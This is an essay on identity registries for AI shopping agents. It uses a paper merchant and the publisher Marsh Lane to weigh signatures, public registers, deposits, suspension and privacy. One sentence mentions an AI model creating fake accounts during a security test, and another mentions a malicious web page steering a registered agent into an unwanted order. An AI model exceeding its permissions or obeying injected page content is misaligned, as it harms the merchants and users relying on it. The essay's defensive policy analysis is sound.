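Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, asks merchants how they will know who placed the next order. Many will soon need an answer, since Birch reports that 10 million people in the US downloaded Meta's Muse agent in 40 days and that purchases through it averaged over $200.

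Suppose a paper merchant receives an order from an agent that says it acts for Marsh Lane, the small publisher. The order is for £9,000 of paper on 30 days' credit, delivered to a warehouse the merchant has never heard of.

If the agent supplies only a number, the merchant has learned nothing useful. Anyone can type a number, so all five abuses remain possible.

If there is also a public register, the merchant can look the number up. An invented number will have no record, as long as the register is reasonably complete. The merchant should search the register directly and ignore any link the agent supplies, for the same reason that authors shouldn't click on a doubtful DOI. But fraudsters can also use the register to find genuine numbers to copy. If one quotes Marsh Lane's number, the merchant will see a record with the right name.

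A signature protects against a copied number, because the copier can't sign without Marsh Lane's private key. If the agent signs the full order, the merchant can detect any change to the quantity or delivery address.

Signatures don't help if the fraudster registered the agent. Someone who buys the domain marshlane-orders.example can obtain a key, name Marsh Lane in the description and sign everything correctly. In *OpenAgenet*, a design for registering and finding agents, Xu (2026) warns that a description alone doesn't establish control or authorisation.

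An honest order can also look wrong if Marsh Lane rents its ordering agent from a software company. ANS records who controls the domain, so its record may identify the software company. Courtney and colleagues would let a customer such as Marsh Lane add its own company identifier and a signed statement authorising the software company to register on its behalf, but both are optional.

The merchant can check by calling Marsh Lane on the phone number from an old invoice, since the number in the agent's record might reach the fraudster. Marsh Lane says it has ordered no paper, so the false registration doesn't deceive the merchant. The merchant should ask about the order and the address as well as the agent, since an attacker may have tricked Marsh Lane's real agent into sending paper to a thief.

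Companies could automate part of this. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a proposal from GLEIF, the foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier, to give companies a verifiable identity that shows who sent an agent, what it can do and for how long. That would spare the merchant a phone call, provided Marsh Lane controls who can issue these authorisations.

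A record can pass all these checks and still contain false metadata. Suppose Marsh Lane states in its record that a manager approves every order over £1,000, when nobody does. The record's number, key and signature are genuine, and the company confirms the order when a merchant calls. That merchant is safe because somebody at Marsh Lane approved the order, but the next may rely on the claim about the manager and decide not to call.

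Shell registrants could also still defraud merchants. Marsh Lane's owner could place the same order through eleven other presses, confirm each one and pay for none, leaving the merchant £108,000 out of pocket. The merchant's best clue would be that all twelve orders were going to one warehouse. Limiting credit for new customers would help more than another identity check.

A ten-minute phone call is worth making for a £9,000 order but could cost more than the profit on a £20 one. For small orders, the merchant could ask for payment in advance, which makes the agent's identity much less important. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) also points out that a service may not need to identify an agent at all, depending on the problem it is trying to solve.

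### How agents differ from books

Publishers take months to produce most books, but software can start an agent in seconds. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol, therefore identifies short-lived helper agents differently from permanent ones. A company's permanent agent gets a name based on the company's domain. A helper that exists for one task uses its own public key as its identifier, so nobody has to issue the identifier or look it up. But anyone can generate a million valid keys, so the idea of an invented identifier barely applies, and you can't tell from a key who made it.

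A bigger difference is that agents change after registration. Cabanac's group could prove Crossref's records wrong by comparing them with the published papers, which had stayed the same. Wayfare can replace the AI model underlying its travel assistant overnight, and nobody outside the company has a copy of the assistant to compare with its record. Chan and colleagues note that claims about an agent's future behaviour may go out of date as the agent keeps running. Logs of what the agent did are the nearest equivalent to a published paper, but each customer sees only their own part.

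Like books, finished AI-generated songs and pictures stay the same unless someone edits them, so anyone can compare one with its signed record or content code. Safeguards that depend on this comparison therefore carry over much better to AI-generated works than to agents.

The five abuses all involve someone misusing an identifier or hiding behind one, but agents can also cause harm without anyone abusing the register. If a malicious web page causes Marsh Lane's properly registered agent to order 900 boxes of paper, every entry in the register may still be true. Unlike books, agents may also register other agents, much as an AI model made fake accounts during a security test.

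Agents have some advantages over books. They can answer a question and sign the reply, and a shop can refuse to deal with them until they do. The shop can also hold an order for an hour while it checks with the customer. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", ways to void or undo an agent's actions. Cancelling an order for paper that hasn't shipped is much easier than recalling a printed book.

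### Open or strict admission

The best argument for open admission is that people who are shut out may work around the registry. China's private publishers bought ISBNs from licensed publishing houses, so the records identified the wrong firm. People refused by an agent registry might run their agents without identifiers, perhaps through an ordinary browser, which would make the agents harder to trace. Open admission also helps people with little money. Crossref's *The GEM program year three and program expansion for 2026* (2026) counts 1,339 members in 77 countries, nearly 5 percent of its membership, that qualify to take part without paying membership or registration fees.

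The argument for strict admission is that open registries have to catch cheats after admitting them. Crossref has expelled about six parties for misconduct in more than six years, and it depends heavily on outsiders to report it. That may be acceptable when the damage is a false citation that a publisher can correct, but it's much less so when an agent can empty a bank account before anyone complains.

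Anyone should be able to register a name for an agent, but agents that handle other people's money should meet stricter conditions, which could include a refundable deposit. If the deposit were £500 per registrant, Marsh Lane would pay £500, while an owner who wanted twelve presses to look independent would pay £6,000. A deposit on every registration would shut out some of the publishers that Crossref's free programme is meant to help, so it should apply only to the riskier uses.

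### Lasting records and quick withdrawal

Old records protect people who did nothing wrong, such as scholars who have cited a DOI and session musicians whose royalties depend on an ISRC. Investigators need these records too. If someone could delete an agent's entry after using the agent to commit fraud, the victims would have trouble proving that the agent had existed.

However, a faulty agent can do a lot of damage while people discuss what to do about it. Courtney and colleagues set a target of 24 hours for monitors to notice a change in an agent's domain records. An agent that placed one order a minute could place 1,440 in that time. Copies of the register cause further delay. Singh and colleagues explain that apps using the MCP Registry, a list of tools for AI agents, keep local copies of its data, so a withdrawn tool may remain visible in an app until that app updates its copy.

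A registry of agents can revoke a certificate and still keep its history. It is harder to act both quickly and fairly on reports of fraud. A competitor could report an honest shop's agent as fraudulent in the week before Christmas, much as some musicians filed false copyright claims against rivals. If an agency took a week to investigate, a real fraudster could keep operating for that week, but if it acted on every report without investigating, it could put honest shops out of business.

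It is probably best to suspend agents quickly on limited evidence and revoke them slowly on strong evidence. ANS already distinguishes reversible suppression from permanent revocation, but it requires several monitors to agree even on suppression, and a small firm's agent may not have several monitors watching it. For agents that can move money, one credible report and a quick check by the agency should be enough for a short suspension. The agency should be required to restore innocent agents promptly.

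### Public records and privacy

People caught the Crossref frauds mainly because the records are public. A registry that showed records only to its own staff would have to find such frauds itself, and Crossref has not been good at this even with access to all of its records.

A public history of someone's agent would reveal far more than a list of publications. Flanagan gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline needs to know very little of this, but companies that pooled their records of the agent could work out the rest. A registry that answers a shop's query about an agent also learns which customer the shop is dealing with. ANS leaves the privacy of such queries to others, though it lets an agent carry a signed receipt that a shop can check without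 contacting the log.

Public registers should therefore list companies that offer agents to the public, but not their customers or what the agents do for them. As Flanagan points out, a shop can learn that an agent has permission to buy without learning who gave it. A trusted intermediary can keep that person's name in case of a dispute. One-person businesses are a harder case, because a public record of the firm also identifies its owner. South Korea had 6,800 one-person publishing houses in 2023, and their owners already accept some publicity in exchange for selling to the public. The same arrangement seems fair for one-person businesses that offer agents, as long as the record gives a business address, not a home address.

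ANS can also run privately, with its log open only to a group of partner companies. This suits a manufacturer and its suppliers, who already know each other. A private log would be a bad choice for agents that deal with strangers, because outsiders couldn't search it for shell registrants or warn others about them.

### One registry or many

A single registry makes lookups more reliable. If every agent had to be in one list, a missing entry would be strong evidence that an identifier was invented. An expelled company couldn't simply move to a competing registry, and an investigator could look for shared addresses in one place.

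But whoever runs the only registry decides who can take part. China's restricted supply of book numbers lets the state filter content. Even a registry that wants to admit everyone may be unable to. Crossref has to turn away organisations from some countries because of sanctions, and if it were the only agency, they couldn't get DOIs anywhere. A single registry could also raise its prices, or leave everyone without service if it broke down.

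Having several registries avoids these problems, but a cheat can choose the weakest. If a shop accepts agents from ten registries, strict checks at nine do little to protect it from someone who signs up with the tenth. Competition may make this worse, because applicants who want a quick answer will prefer a registry that asks fewer questions.

The DOI system combines the two. According to Crossref, nine agencies register DOIs, using separate systems and no shared format for their records. One resolver finds them all, so a reader can test any DOI in the same place without knowing who issued it. AI agents would benefit from the same arrangement, plus a shared list of expelled registrants.

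Nobody has agreed on such an arrangement yet. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes competing proposals from domain companies, including Verisign and Identity Digital. The Internet Engineering Task Force held a special session on finding agents in Vienna in July 2026, but had not formed a working group by the time of Domain Brief's report. OpenAgenet has several registration services under one central platform, but coordination between multiple such platforms is unfinished. The domain companies' commercial interests may slow agreement on a shared system.

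Groundmark, a project led by the domain industry veteran Elliot Noss, has a useful design for a world with many registries. It has no central registry. An agent signs its requests, its public key is stored in the domain's records, and an identity service confirms who operates the agent. The service must disclose how it checked, so a shop could refuse agents whose operators had only ticked a box and accept those whose identity service had called the company.
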